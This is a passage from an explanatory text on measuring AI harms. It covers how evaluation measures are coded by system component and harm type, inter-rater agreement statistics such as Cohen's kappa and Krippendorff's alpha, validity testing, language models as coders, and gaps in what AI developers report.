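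Double coding is much rarer for interpersonal harm, where 231 measures have about 255 component codes in total, so at most about 24 measures can have more than one. This is probably because a questionnaire about trust clearly belongs to one of the five components, as does a check on whether someone could identify individuals in a dataset. Fairness researchers more often use a model's outputs as evidence about the model, which makes it unclear which of the two they have measured.

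A share also depends on its denominator. Measures of the model make up 57% of all measures but only about 40% of all component codes, because a measure can have more than one code. The 57% is the chance that a randomly picked measure assesses the model, while the 40% also depends on how many codes the other measures received. A similar difference probably explains why the two papers on the dataset report different shares for fairness, 46.4% in one and 45.0% in the other. Dividing the 367 fairness measures by all 791 measures gives the higher figure, and dividing them by roughly 815 principle codes gives the lower one.

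If the team had allowed only one component per measure, the percentages would add up to 100. But the coders would have had to choose arbitrarily for at least 200 measures, and readers could not have told which ones. Keeping both codes is better as long as readers know about the overlap. They should also know that a measure with two codes does not necessarily test how the two components work together.

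### Other ways to divide a system

Researchers have divided AI systems into components in other ways, and the component a measure belongs to can depend on the scheme. Two well-known schemes come from work on generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) use three layers of evaluation that differ in how much context they include. The capability layer covers the technology on its own, including training data, the model and its outputs. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers effects on society, the economy and the environment. For false information, for example, an evaluator could test how often a system gets facts wrong, then whether users believe the errors, and then whether people come to trust the news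 less.

*Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems in Systems and Society* (Solaiman, Talat and colleagues, 2023) divides evaluation into two levels, developed in workshops with experts from industry, universities, civil society and government. The base level covers whatever an evaluator can assess before anyone has chosen a use for the system. The people-and-society level covers the system's effects in a particular setting.

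The OECD also has a broader scheme than the definition that Rismani and colleagues used. Its framework to help policymakers classify AI systems (OECD, 2022) has three dimensions for a system's technical parts and two for its surroundings, People & Planet and Economic Context.

The table places three measures from the bank in each scheme, going by the published descriptions.

| Scheme | Divisions | Embedding association test | Officers' trust scale | Electricity used in operation |
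|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rismani and colleagues | Data/input; model; output; user-output interaction; full system | Model | User-output interaction | Full system |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Capability; human interaction; systemic impact | Capability | Human interaction | Capability |
| Solaiman and colleagues | Base system; people and society | Base system | People and society | Base system |
| OECD | Data & Input; AI Model; Task & Output; People & Planet; Economic Context | AI Model | People & Planet | People & Planet |

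The two papers differ most on where to place electricity use. Rismani and colleagues assign most measures of sustainability to the full system, because the total includes everything that draws power. Weidinger and colleagues put energy use in the capability layer, because an evaluator can measure it without studying any people or places. They treat it as an early indicator of environmental damage and keep the systemic impact layer for the damage itself, such as a data centre's effect on nearby water sources. The full system is the bank's own technology and procedures, while systemic impact happens in the world around the bank.

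The same measure can also belong to different categories within one scheme, depending on when it is used. Solaiman and colleagues treat unequal performance between groups as a base-level matter when the evaluator is testing a general-purpose model. They call for testing again once someone uses the model for a high-risk task, such as financial services. A gap in how well the bank's assistant serves different groups would therefore belong to the base level when the developer tests the language model, and to people and society once the bank uses it for loans.

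Even the association test's assignment is less settled than it appears in the table. Solaiman and colleagues list comparisons of embeddings among the ways to study a dataset, while Rismani and colleagues list association tests under the model. Both can be right, because a researcher who creates embeddings from the bank's old case notes to study the notes is measuring data, while one who extracts embeddings from the assistant is measuring a model.

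Some measures have no obvious place among the five components that Rismani and colleagues use. For example, the people who label training data and check outputs may spend hours looking at violent material, but no component clearly covers them because they are neither part of the data nor users of the finished system. Solaiman and colleagues include these workers' conditions at the base level, and Weidinger and colleagues include harm to them under human interaction. Rismani and colleagues say that future work should go beyond the five components.

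The five components are the most useful to an engineer looking for the part to repair, because the three-layer scheme combines data, model and output in its capability layer. The three layers make it easier to see whether anyone has assessed more than the technology, although the boundaries between them are gradual. When testers try to provoke a system into misbehaving, for instance, its responses are evidence about capability, but the effort the testers need belongs to human interaction because it shows how hard the system would be to misuse.

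Both schemes for generative AI remain in use. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on why people label the same text differently, adopts the three-layer scheme by Weidinger and colleagues. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) used the base level of the two-level scheme to score what developers and outsiders report about AI models. They left out effects on people and society because these depend on how someone uses a model, which its developer often does not know. They also rejected the three-layer scheme as too narrowly concerned with how models behave. That criticism fits the capability layer, but the other two layers cover people and their surroundings.

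Counts from one scheme can't be compared directly with counts from another, because the schemes draw the boundaries between categories differently. For example, Rismani and colleagues assign 57% of measures to the model. A review could find that most evaluations were in the capability layer without contradicting that figure, because the capability layer also includes measures of data, outputs and energy.

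### The lead coder and the missing agreement figure

Two researchers independently assigned harms to the first 100 measures, then discussed their differences until they agreed. The lead researcher coded most of the other 691 and consulted the second researcher on difficult cases.

Neither paper reports how often the two researchers had chosen the same code before they talked. The first 100 measures would have been enough to calculate inter-rater agreement and show whether some harms caused more disagreement than others. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether the discussions settled a few odd cases or half the sample. Reuel and colleagues faced a similar problem when they scored reports for detail from 0 to 3. Two annotators independently scored a subset of 390 items, and the team published the agreement statistics and an analysis of how much the results depended on who did the scoring.

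Rismani and colleagues describe their analysis as reflexive and acknowledge that their selection, extraction and categorisation of the measures were therefore somewhat subjective. They drew on reflexive thematic analysis, developed by Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke, which treats the researcher's interpretation as part of the work rather than an error to remove. Following this approach, they describe their own backgrounds. All of them work in the United States or Canada, and they come from fields including computer science, robotics and sociology. One of them, Renee Shelby, also led the work on the harm categories, so the team knew those categories well, but she was poorly placed to test them independently.

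This is a fair defence of the broad themes in their work, such as the observation that researchers take most measurements far from the people who might be harmed, because readers can look at the examples and decide whether they agree. It is a weaker defence of a figure like 57.3%, which is only useful if another careful coder would get a similar number.

In the dataset paper, Rismani and colleagues also argue that their results are reliable because the main trends match those in earlier reviews. Those reviews covered much of the same literature, so the match supports the general pattern but does not show that any particular measure was coded correctly.

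Disagreement between coders could change some of the results more easily than others. The collection has 116 more measures of the model than of the output, but at least 200 measures have both codes. If a second coder removed the model code from 117 of those, output would have more measures than the model. The shortage of data/input measures is less sensitive to disagreement. Even if that coder removed the model code from all 200, the model would still have 253 measures, nearly twice as many as the 128 for data/input.

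## How taxonomies and codings are tested

Researchers can test a set of categories by checking whether coders agree, whether every case has a category, whether experts and users outside the team can apply the categories, and whether the categories capture the intended concept. A good result on one test is weak evidence of good results on the others. For example, two coders can agree on every item even if a category means something other than its name suggests.

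### Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Rismani and colleagues published no agreement figure for their 791 measures, so the numbers in this example are invented. Two coders sort each of 100 measures into one of two classes, model or output. They both choose model for 60 measures and output for 20. They disagree on the other 20. For ten of those, the first coder chooses model and the second chooses output, and for the other ten they do the reverse. Their raw agreement is 80 out of 100, or 0.80.

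Luck would produce some of that agreement. Each coder chose model 70 times and output 30 times. If both had picked labels at random in those proportions, they would still have matched on more than half of the measures:

chance agreement = (0.70 × 0.70) + (0.30 × 0.30) = 0.58

Cohen's kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that the coders could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 ÷ 0.42 = 0.52

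A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means that the coders disagree systematically. This kappa is also quite uncertain because it comes from a sample of 100, and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.34 to 0.71.

Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is very high. Suppose the coders also look for a rare class, and each finds one example among the 100 measures, but not the same one. They agree on the other 98 measures only that the class is absent. Chance agreement is 0.9802, slightly higher than the observed 0.98, so kappa falls just below zero.

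Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha calculates expected disagreement from the pooled labels of all coders. In the main example, the pool has 140 model labels and 60 output labels, and two labels drawn from it at random would differ 42.2% of the time. The coders actually differed on 20% of the measures, so alpha is 1 − (0.20 ÷ 0.422), or 0.53, almost the same as kappa. Researchers often prefer alpha because it works with any number of coders and with missing data.

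By Klaus Krippendorff's convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones. Researchers describe similar values differently. Jiao and colleagues call an alpha of 0.67 "only moderate", while Allmendinger and colleagues describe a set of kappas that starts at 0.66 as substantial to almost perfect.

### Recent agreement figures

Since late 2025, several teams have published figures for agreement between coders on AI incidents. Jiao and colleagues had two of their researchers independently code 150 incidents involving children. Allmendinger and colleagues used two language models to code incidents for their study of company filings. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers classified the root causes of breakdowns in services that run trained models for customers. In *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), Bajaj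 sorted failures of deployed language models into six classes and asked an outside engineer to recode some of them.

| Source | Coders | What they coded | Items coded twice | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Two researchers | Harm category | 150 | alpha 0.73 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Two researchers | Failure mode | 150 | alpha 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Two researchers | Worst-case flag, for harm that reports could not confirm | 150 | kappa 0.58 |
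| Allmendinger and colleagues | Two language models | Risk type | About 900 | kappa 0.88 to 0.90 |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Two language models | Impact layer | About 900 | kappa 0.73 to 0.80 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Engineers | Root cause | 31 | kappa 0.89 |
| Bajaj | The author and one engineer | Failure class | 20 | kappa 1.00 |

The perfect score at the bottom comes from the smallest sample. Bajaj and the engineer agreed on all 20 incidents, where the agreement expected by chance was 0.21. Two coders who agree on only 86% of incidents in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on 20 in a row, and their kappa would be about 0.82. So if the 20 incidents are typical, the result is compatible with any kappa from about 0.82 upwards.

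That is a respectable lower limit for the scheme as a whole, but the sample provides very little evidence about any one class. The 20 incidents cover five classes, so each class has about four. Coders who agreed on a class only half the time would still agree on all four incidents about once in 16 tries. Coders could also confuse any of ten pairs of classes, and 20 incidents can't test many of those. Bajaj alone coded the other 30 incidents in the dataset.

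*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* reports similar uncertainty from its 31 incidents, with a 95% interval of 0.75 to 1.00.

### Why coders agree less on causes

The coders in the study of children agreed less on why an incident happened (0.67) than on what harm it did (0.73). This gap is small and could be partly luck. With 150 incidents, I roughly estimate that each figure is uncertain by nearly 0.09 in either direction.

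Allmendinger and colleagues found a wider gap of a similar kind. Their models agreed well when choosing a risk type from the 24 MIT subdomains, but less well when choosing an impact layer from only three options, the layers of Weidinger and colleagues. The impact layer records where the harm first arose, which is closer to a question about cause. Part of the gap may come from the codebook, which has an ordered list of rules for close calls between risk types. One rule assigns exposed personal data to privacy but an attack on the AI system itself to security, even if the attack leaked data.

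Causes are harder to code. News reports usually describe what happened to the victim, but reporters may know little about how the company designed or tested the system. An incident can also have many causes, and Jiao and colleagues allowed only one primary failure mode, the one closest to the harm. At a Baltimore-area high school, an AI weapons detector mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. Jiao and colleagues coded this as a reliability failure, but also noted that nobody had to confirm the alert before police responded. Since that missing check came after the detector's mistake, another coder could reasonably have called it the closer cause and coded the incident as inadequate oversight.

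Some causes are hard to identify because a report may leave out the relevant facts. The coders had particular trouble distinguishing improper use from malicious use, which depends on what the user intended. They also had trouble distinguishing violations of contextual norms, such as offering children an unsuitable product, from breaches of governance rules. Jiao and colleagues therefore treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional.

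The engineers' kappa of 0.89 shows that people can agree on causes under better conditions. They chose among four broad causes, such as infrastructure failure and model configuration failure. Two raters had tested the rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and revised it where they disagreed. The engineers probably also had more technical detail than a newspaper report would include.

### Empty categories and missing ones

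A coverage test checks whether every case fits a category. Researchers usually run one by sorting a large collection of real cases, which can reveal empty categories as well as cases that don't fit any category.

Jiao and colleagues list 14 types of harm to individual children, and 24 types of wider harm, that they found in none of their 1,331 incidents. Seven of the 24 are environmental, including noise pollution and water shortages. These are unlikely to appear in news about AI and children, so their absence is no reason to delete them. "Anxiety / distress" is empty because the codebook also has a type called "emotional distress", whose definition includes anxiety, and the coders assigned 36 incidents to that type instead. The two should probably be merged. In another 112 incidents, the reports had too little detail for the coders to assign any harm to an individual, which is a gap in the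 evidence rather than in the taxonomy.

One of Bajaj's six classes, operational failures, had no real incidents. Bajaj filled it with six composites made from anonymised patterns of failure at companies. They illustrate the class, but they can't show that outsiders would recognise a real example.

Which categories seem necessary can depend on which cases are chosen. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares the risks that developers, researchers and journalists describe. The team collected more than 460,000 model cards, the pages on which developers document their models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those sections contained only the blank template. The rest yielded 37,401 mentions of risks, which the team reduced to 2,863 distinct risks. The team then compared all 37,401 mentions with 967 risks in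 the MIT repository and 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

Developers wrote mostly about two of the seven MIT domains. Discrimination and toxicity made up 44% of the risks in model cards but 27% of the incidents, and system failures and limitations made up 37% of the risks and 24% of the incidents. The table shows the other five domains. Its last column gives newer figures from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which also classifies incidents from the AI Incident Database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) reports these figures from an export of 1,498 incidents.

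| Domain | Model cards | MIT repository | Incidents to January 2025 | Incidents to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% | 38% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% | 2% |

Socioeconomic and environmental harm accounts for almost a fifth of the risks in the research literature, but it is so rare in model cards that someone who tested the MIT domains on those alone might conclude it hardly needs a category. Rao and colleagues think researchers are looking further ahead than developers, since these harms build up slowly and are hard to trace to one event. They also think developers and researchers both give misuse too little attention, because it depends on human behaviour that is hard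 to predict.

The shares for model cards include copies, so a risk section that many developers reused is counted many times. The growth in misuse between the last two columns may partly reflect a difference in coding, because Rao and colleagues classified the incidents themselves.

A missing category can be harder to notice than an empty one. Rao and colleagues also sorted the developers' risks with an earlier taxonomy from Google DeepMind, which has no category for system failures and limitations. Risks of that kind went into the category for representation and toxicity instead of being left unclassified. That category's share was over 62%, compared with 44% for the nearest MIT domain. Anyone who saw only the 62% figure would have thought developers wrote mostly about bias and offensive content. An "other" option would have made the gap visible.

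*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gap in an MIT taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risks, which was built from 13 published frameworks. The researchers compared the taxonomy with what organisations reportedly did after 6,893 recorded incidents, and added nine subcategories for responses such as lawsuits, compensation and denial. These subcategories received between 37% and 42% of the labels, depending on the database. These shares overstate the gap, because some of the additions only divide existing subcategories more finely. But the frameworks did lack a category for denying responsibility, because they described what a careful organisation should do.

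The team then tried the expanded taxonomy on 50 articles not used to build it, and every response fitted. Testing on fresh cases is good practice, but the team had found these articles by keyword and picked them by hand, and some described incidents already in the databases.

A taxonomy can cover every case if its categories are broad enough, so full coverage may be worth little. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether incident categories can cover every case without overlapping and still be specific enough to be informative.

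### Use by outsiders

Both coders in the study of children belonged to the research team, and people who write categories also know the unwritten rules for using them. The coders' agreement therefore does not show that a regulator or a school could use the published codebook equally well.

Bajaj's study has a better design in this respect, despite its size. The outside coder, a machine-learning engineer at Meta, received only the class definitions and descriptions of the incidents, with no worked examples. But Bajaj cites a paper the engineer had written on failures in deployed AI systems, so the engineer may already have thought about the problem in similar terms.

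In two of the incidents, a language model produced false legal advice or made-up citations. The scheme has one class for the mechanism, a fault in the model, and another for the consequence, legal liability. Both coders chose the class for the consequence. If the engineer had chosen the class for the mechanism, kappa would have dropped from 1.00 to about 0.87. A written rule for such cases would make the result depend less on who does the coding.

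None of these studies asked ordinary users to apply the categories. The bank could run a simple test of this kind by giving compliance staff and loan officers the definitions and a few cases, including that of the nurse who lost her flat, and checking whether they assign each case to the same category. People who have been through similar refusals could also take part, since their accounts are often missing from the records. In the study of children, every incident came through a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none came from a child.

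Experts can understand a set of categories and still rank their importance differently from a ranking based on recorded incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compares the two kinds of ranking for security risks in language-model applications. Experts ranked prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, first, but it came 12th in the incident ranking. Misinformation came second in the incident ranking and 13th in the expert ranking.

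Three of the 20 risks could not be measured in the incident data, so the analysis compares the two rankings on the remaining 17. It uses a weighted kappa, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. The result was 0.20, with a 90% interval of −0.16 to 0.57. Because the interval includes zero, the rankings may agree no better than chance. Agreement may be low because the experts misjudged the risks, or because victims and journalists seldom notice a prompt injection. Kappa can't distinguish between these explanations, because it only measures how closely the rankings agree.

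### Why agreement is not validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is said to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, explain it with a four-level framework adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. They use the example of a test of how often an AI system produces demeaning text.

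1. The background concept includes everything that people might mean by "demeaning text".
2. The systematized concept is one explicit version of it. An evaluator might list patterns such as comparing a social group to animals, to objects or to a disease.
3. The instrument is whatever produces the measurements, such as a classifier trained to find those patterns.
4. The measurements are the individual results, here a yes or no for each pattern in each output.

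Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers tend to jump from the first level to the third. Their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping. Both relied on crowdworkers who had only a broad definition of a stereotype and had to fill in the rest from their own understanding, so it is unclear what the scores measure.

Harm codes have the same four levels. For allocative harm, the background concept is roughly that people unfairly lose out on something they need. The systematized concept is the written definition by Shelby and colleagues. The codebook and the coders who apply it are the instrument, and the code they give each measure is the measurement. Kappa compares two people's measurements made with the same instrument, so it can't detect a problem with the instrument or the definition.

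Suppose a codebook told coders to choose allocative harm whenever a paper used data about loans. The rule would be easy to follow, and the coders' kappa might be close to 1. But they would also assign allocative harm to a paper that used loan data to test whether a bank's assistant describes one community as unreliable with money, which is a representational harm.

Low agreement is also ambiguous. Coders may disagree because the rules are unclear, in which case better rules will help, or because they have different concepts in mind. Wallach and colleagues point out that hate speech can mean speech that promotes violence or speech that denies the basic standing of vulnerable groups. A team could raise its kappa by choosing one meaning and training everyone to use it, but people who use the other meaning would still think the results were wrong. Writing down the systematized concept at least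 lets them see which meaning the team chose and argue about it without needing to understand the classifier.

Testing validity therefore requires evidence from outside the coding. One approach is to check whether an instrument covers every relevant part of the concept, which Wallach and colleagues call content validity. Another is to compare its results with those of an already validated instrument, which tests convergent validity. *Measurement to Meaning* connects such evidence to the specific claim someone wants to make. A high score in mathematics, for example, might indicate broad reasoning ability or only skill at mathematics tests. Kappa likewise supports the narrow claim that another coder with the same rules would probably assign the same codes.

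Allmendinger and colleagues went further than most by testing an assumption their study depends on, that if an incident and a company's warning share a risk type, the warning describes the harm that occurred. They checked 94 such pairs. In 89 of them the warning did describe the harm, though almost half of those warnings were very general. This is evidence about validity, but language models made the judgments.

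### Language models as coders

Language models can code collections of incidents too large for most teams to read and code by hand. Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to code 9,001 incidents. They required it to support each label with an exact quotation from the source, which makes the labels easier to check. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a smaller model from the same developer, independently coded a tenth of the incidents. A person also coded 100 incidents, and the agreement between that person and Opus 5.5, measured by kappa, was 0.92.

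Models can match human coders on some tasks. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports agreement on whether incidents matched a given topic. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, the average kappa was 0.69 between a model and a person, and 0.56 between two people. For chatbots, the figures were 0.81 and 0.68. The test used one model, one run and at most four people per topic. One person agreed perfectly with the model on chatbots, possibly because they had seen its labels.

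Allmendinger and colleagues compared a person's labels with a model's and reported a single kappa of 0.92 for all the labels combined. That figure does not show how well the two agreed on the impact layer, where the two models tested had more trouble than on anything except identifying who deployed a system. Reporting the agreement between person and model for each label would be more useful.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on how people check its work. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the risks in the MIT repository into the seven domains, and it matched the existing human labels 83% of the time. Many of the mismatches were defensible. For example, GPT-4o labeled the use of an ideal system for a purpose its creators never intended as misuse, while the MIT coders had put it under system failures and limitations. When Rao and colleagues reviewed GPT-4o's labels in their own catalog,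 however, they judged fewer than 1% to be wrong. A reviewer can accept any label that seems reasonable, even one they might not have chosen themselves. The review probably found the clear mistakes, but the 83% figure is a better guide to how often a second coder would choose the same domain.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence that their codes are correct if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model miscodes 10 of 100 incidents. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about one incident and they will disagree on about 18, which the researchers can then investigate. If they miscode the same 10 in the same way, they will agree on all 100 and kappa will be 1, even though 10 of the codes are wrong.

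Models from the same developer may well share mistakes, since they probably have similar training. Two Claude models judged the 94 pairs. Each found five pairs in which the warning did not describe the harm, and four of those were the same. If Claude models too readily count a vague warning as a match, both would have made that error, and the true number of matches would be below 89. Nobody has measured whether they do. Rao and colleagues ran GPT-4o three times and kept the categories that came up at least twice, which removes random variation but not consistent mistakes. Human coders with the same training can also share mistakes, as the two coders in Bajaj's study might have.

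Using models from different developers reduces this risk. Popchanovska and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to extract organisations' responses from news articles, then had Claude Opus 5.5 check a sample against the articles. Claude judged 325 of 375 statements (87%) to be faithful. Most of the others left out a qualification or the source of a claim, so that what a company said it had done was recorded as fact. The errors were concentrated in articles in languages other than English. Systematic errors like these don't cancel out in a large dataset, and a random sample of 100 incidents may include too few non-English reports to reveal them. Human coders would learn more by checking extra cases from those languages and from the categories where the models disagree most.

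## Which components existing measures cover

Researchers have published many more measures of models and their outputs than of data or users. Of the 791 measures that Rismani and colleagues coded, more than half assess the model, about a quarter assess the interaction between users and outputs, and about a sixth assess the data or input.

### Counts by principle and by harm

These shares combine subjects that researchers measure in very different parts of an AI system. A dash in the table means Rismani and colleagues give no separate figure. For fairness and transparency, they give one combined figure for the model and output, which appears in both columns. The model and output figures for quality-of-service harm are the totals minus the figures for the other harms.

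| Measures of | Number | Data/input | Model | Output | User-output interaction | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 791 | 16.2% | 57.3% | 42.6% | 25.4% | About 3% |
| Fairness | 367 | – | 87.5% combined | 87.5% combined | – | – |
| Transparency | 167 | – | 67.7% combined | 67.7% combined | 32.3% | – |
| Privacy | 112 | 63.4% | – | – | – | – |
| Trust | 84 | – | – | – | 96.4% | – |
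| Representational harm | 104 | 19.2% | 79.8% | 71.2% | 0 | 0 |
| Allocative harm | 198 | 11.6% | 83.8% | 69.7% | 7.1% | – |
| Quality-of-service harm | 53 | 0 | 84.9% | 83.0% | 9.4% | 0 |
| Interpersonal harm | 231 | 31.2% | 22.5% | 7.4% | 49.4% | – |
| Social system harm | 205 | 6.3% | 52.2% | 31.2% | 33.2% | 10.7% |

The four principles in the table account for about 90% of the measures, and fairness alone for almost half. Fairness measures mostly assess models and outputs, so they largely determine the overall pattern. The other seven principles have only 79 measures in total, and 49 of those assess the user-output interaction. Sustainability is the exception, since 15 of its 17 measures assess the full system.

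The user-output interaction is less well covered for most purposes than the figure of 25.4% implies. Of its 201 measures, 81 are about trust, and 182 signal interpersonal or social system harm. Only 19 of the 355 measures of representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms, or about 5%, assess the interaction. A researcher studying the bank could therefore choose from dozens of measures of whether loan officers trust the assistant, but would find far fewer for checking whether officers treat applicants from groups A and B differently after reading its explanations.

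Privacy has a similar effect on the figure for data, because it supplies 71 of the 128 measures of data/input. Of the 679 measures that are not about privacy, only 57 (about 8%) assess data. For the bank's loan records, the literature offers more ways to check whether somebody could identify an applicant than to check whether the records represent group B fairly.

The 205 measures of social system harm also cover less than a reader might expect from the total, because 139 of them measure transparency. Many of these assess explanations, for example by testing whether the features listed as important in an explanation affect the model's performance. Such tests are useful for evaluating the bank's assistant, but they provide little information about the bank's effect on the surrounding districts.

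### The empty cells

No measure of representational harm in the collection assesses the user-output interaction or the full system. Researchers counted stereotypes in data, models and outputs, but did not measure how readers responded to the stereotypes. The collection also has no measures of quality-of-service harm for data/input or the full system.

Some harms have no measures for any component. Rismani and colleagues found none for technology-facilitated violence, a type of interpersonal harm that includes the fake nude images of schoolgirls in Almendralejo. The 205 measures they collected for social system harm all relate to the environment or the loss of information. None cover cultural, socio-economic, or political and civic harm, so the collection has no measure for the damage to districts that gradually lost access to credit.

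At least one of these gaps depends partly on how the team coded the measures. The collection includes a questionnaire on whether people feel an AI system has treated them as less than fully human. The coders filed it under interpersonal harm because it concerns users' well-being. But demeaning a social group is a representational harm. A researcher could fill the empty cell by giving the questionnaire to two groups and comparing their answers.

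### Audits of generative AI

Weidinger and colleagues listed the safety evaluations of generative AI they knew of in October 2023. Most belonged to their capability layer, which covers the technology on its own, and few examined human interaction or effects on society. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024) reached the same conclusion in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, after a more systematic search that collected over 200 evaluations published by 15 December 2023. This isn't independent confirmation, because all 13 people behind the earlier review also worked on the later one.

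In the earlier review, 75% of evaluations tested text. In the later one, Rauh and colleagues found four evaluations of generated audio and none of generated video. They also found few evaluations of malicious use, harm to people's autonomy, or socio-economic and environmental harm. The earlier review listed the same gaps, except that it included leaks of private or hazardous information instead of malicious use. The list changed after two months and a wider search, so the exact ranking of the gaps is less certain than the general shortage.

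Which components get measured depends partly on what researchers can access. Anyone who can send prompts to a commercial model can test its outputs, but the developer usually keeps the training data and safety filters private. Rauh and colleagues found that evaluators of generative AI mostly tested outputs and seldom tested the data or filters. In the older collection by Rismani and colleagues, more measures applied to the model than to the output. This may be because researchers who train their own small model to screen loans can examine all of it.

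Another reason is that different organisations can run different tests. Google DeepMind (2023) assigns most of the responsibility for testing capability to model developers, for testing human interaction to the companies that build applications, and for testing effects on society to outside organisations. This division is sensible because the developer of the bank's language model can't observe the loan officers. But model developers publish many of the evaluations, often when they announce a new model, so their tests are the most visible.

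Studies with people also seem to be less common in some parts of AI research than the 25.4% might suggest. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) reports that about 9% of papers at two leading AI conferences, AAAI and NeurIPS, involved human data between 2021 and 2023. The 9% covers papers on every subject, so it is not directly comparable with the 25.4%. Rismani and colleagues searched a library that includes the main conferences on human-computer interaction, where researchers routinely use questionnaires and experiments.

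### What developers and outsiders report

A measure can exist without anyone applying it to a particular model, so Reuel and colleagues examined what people report. They scored 186 reports that developers published when releasing models and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders, on seven topics. A score of 0 means no evaluation of the topic, 1 means a vague mention, 2 means concrete results with little about the method, and 3 means enough detail to understand the results properly. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

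These averages are not directly comparable because a developer's release report received a 0 for every topic it left out, while outside sources were scored only on the topics they evaluated. For instance, a university team that tested a model for bias did not get a 0 for leaving out the model's electricity use.

The published data make it possible to estimate how much this matters. The release reports alone averaged about 0.56, since the 0.77 appears to include reports that developers published later. They covered a topic in 429 of 1,302 possible cases, or 33%. Their average on the topics they did cover was therefore:

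0.56 ÷ 0.33 = 1.7

Developers still gave less detail than outsiders, but slightly more than half of the difference comes from topics that developers left out altogether. The scores also reflect how fully a report describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was, so a detailed account of a badly designed test could score 3.

The next table shows how often release reports covered each topic and the number of scores that outside evaluations received. A study that tested several models has several scores.

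| Topic | Release reports covering it | Scores for outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harm | 33% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 35% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 41% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 17% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 46% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 8% | 0 |

Outsiders concentrated on sensitive content, such as hate speech, which accounts for 51% of their scores. Their high average therefore mostly reflects topics they can test through a model's outputs. The developers' figures for environmental and financial costs are generous because a report could score 1 just by naming the hardware or running time from which a reader might estimate the cost.

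Reporting on environmental costs has also declined. Release reports averaged between 1.4 and 2.3 on these costs in the last three quarters of 2022, but below 0.3 in each of the first three quarters of 2025. Reuel and colleagues describe a similar decline for bias, and point to Meta, which reported in detail on its early Llama models but only vaguely on its latest release. The overall average for bias has declined less steadily. It fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then rose to 1.09 in the third, although that quarter included only 11 models.

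The researchers interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models and heard several reasons for leaving topics out. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies avoided reporting on the environment because they did not want to look bad. Ten interviews can't show how common these motives are, but they fit the fall in environmental reporting, because developers had already shown they could produce the figures.

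This audit left out effects that depend on how people use a model, so it doesn't test whether interaction measures are scarce. It found a shortage outside the five components, since only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned the work of the people who label data and moderate content.

### Facts that only developers can supply

An outsider can estimate how often a model produces insults by sending it thousands of prompts, but prompting cannot reliably reveal where its training data came from, how many people labelled the data, what they earned or how much computing power the training took. Reuel and colleagues conclude that only developers can report authoritatively on their data sources, moderation labour, costs and infrastructure.

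All nine Anthropic models in the study were closed, meaning the public could not download them. Outside evaluations of these models received 101 scores for sensitive content and none for environmental costs. For Ai2, a non-profit whose models anyone can download, the numbers were six and five. Someone who can run a model on their own computer can measure the electricity it uses to answer questions, but they still need the developer's records to work out how much its training used.

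Even developers may lack some of the facts. One interviewee said some companies that rent out computing power won't disclose a data centre's postcode. The location matters because the same amount of electricity causes more emissions in some places than in others.

Reuel and colleagues attribute the lack of reporting on labour partly to a shortage of reliable methods. That explanation seems incomplete, because they also list existing standards, including the Fairwork principles from the Oxford Internet Institute. A developer also needs no new method to report how many people it employed through contractors and how much it paid them. A general score for workers' well-being would be harder to produce.

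The bank depends on the developer of its language model in the same way. It can test whether the assistant describes applicants from one community as unreliable, but it can't trace such descriptions to particular training data without the developer's help.

### When a low count is a gap

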